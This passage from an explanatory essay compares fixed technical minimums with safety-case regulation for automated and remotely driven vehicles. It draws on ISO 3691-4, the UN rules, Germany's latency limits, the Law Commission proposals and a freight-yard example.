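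Some of the evidence therefore has to come from sources other than repeated runs. ISO 3691-4 requires personnel detection to meet a reliability grade called performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take three million failure-free hours, or more than 340 years on one truck. Engineers instead estimate the rate from the reliability of the parts, the use of duplicate channels and the chance that the truck detects its own faults. That estimate covers only equipment faults, so it does not show that working sensors will recognise every person.

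Simulation can cover many more situations if it reproduces the sensors' mistakes as well as their successes. The UN rules therefore require simulation tools to meet credibility criteria. Formal proofs, such as the one for passive safety, cover every value of their variables but depend on the sensors detecting the obstacle. Records from normal work can reveal cases that nobody thought to test, but the yard must be safe enough to operate before anyone can collect them. A fleet operator might start at 5 km/h, when failures are easier to avoid and less harmful, and raise the speed as evidence accumulates.

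### Fixed minimums or a safety case

Regulators can set the same technical minimum for every vehicle, as with the German latency limit and the ISO test cylinders, or ask the organisation responsible to argue that its own operation is safe, as the Law Commission proposes. The UN rules lean towards the second approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the rules' safety-case approach with a single performance threshold, and a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs says they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests.

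An earlier UN regulation gives a person at least ten seconds to take over from an automated lane-keeping system. According to the British call for evidence, the draft of the new UN regulation set no minimum transition time and left the manufacturer to justify its choice in the safety case. A fixed ten seconds is easy to check, but it may be too short for a driver who has been asleep and longer than necessary for one who is watching the road.

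Supporters of safety cases object that fixed numerical limits don't adjust enough to the setting. In the Swiss trial, remote operators steered accurately at 6 km/h with a delay of 850 milliseconds. The German formula would cut their speed to 1.4 km/h and then lower still, even on an empty test track. The Law Commission similarly favours judging each operation separately, because a slow pod in a limited space is easier to make safe than a heavy lorry on a motorway. It also considered knowledge in 2023 too limited to set universal standards for networks or workstations.

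Fixed minimums have an advantage when the applicant has reason to be optimistic. Trilvee wanted to use remotely driven cars without paying for a full automated driving system, so it stood to benefit commercially if an ordinary stop was good enough. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking was a reasoned response to false alarms, and its engineers might have defended it convincingly on paper. A simple requirement to brake as soon as the system recognised an imminent collision with a person would have prohibited the pause.

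A regulator also needs enough staff and expertise to challenge a safety case. If the company supplies the simulation, chooses the scenarios and interprets the results, an inspector may struggle to find what it left out. The Law Commission's proposals include a duty of candour, which would make withholding relevant safety information a breach in itself. Audits and crash reports can be a further check, but crash reports come only after someone has been exposed to the risk.

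A company can meet a minimum requirement and do nothing more. The UN braking range that starts at 20 km/h leaves out the lower speeds at which a remotely driven van might be closest to pedestrians, so a safety case for that van would have to cover them. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

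Germany combines the two approaches. Its regulation sets the latency and top speed and requires emergency braking, while the owner must submit a safety concept for the whole remote-driving system. This division would also suit the freight yard. Any tractor that cannot detect a person lying in the lane puts them at risk, so a regulator can reasonably specify the test object and require the tractor to stop short of it. The right response to a lost connection depends on whether there is a railway siding, a slope or a cyclist behind, so the fleet operator has to assess it on site.
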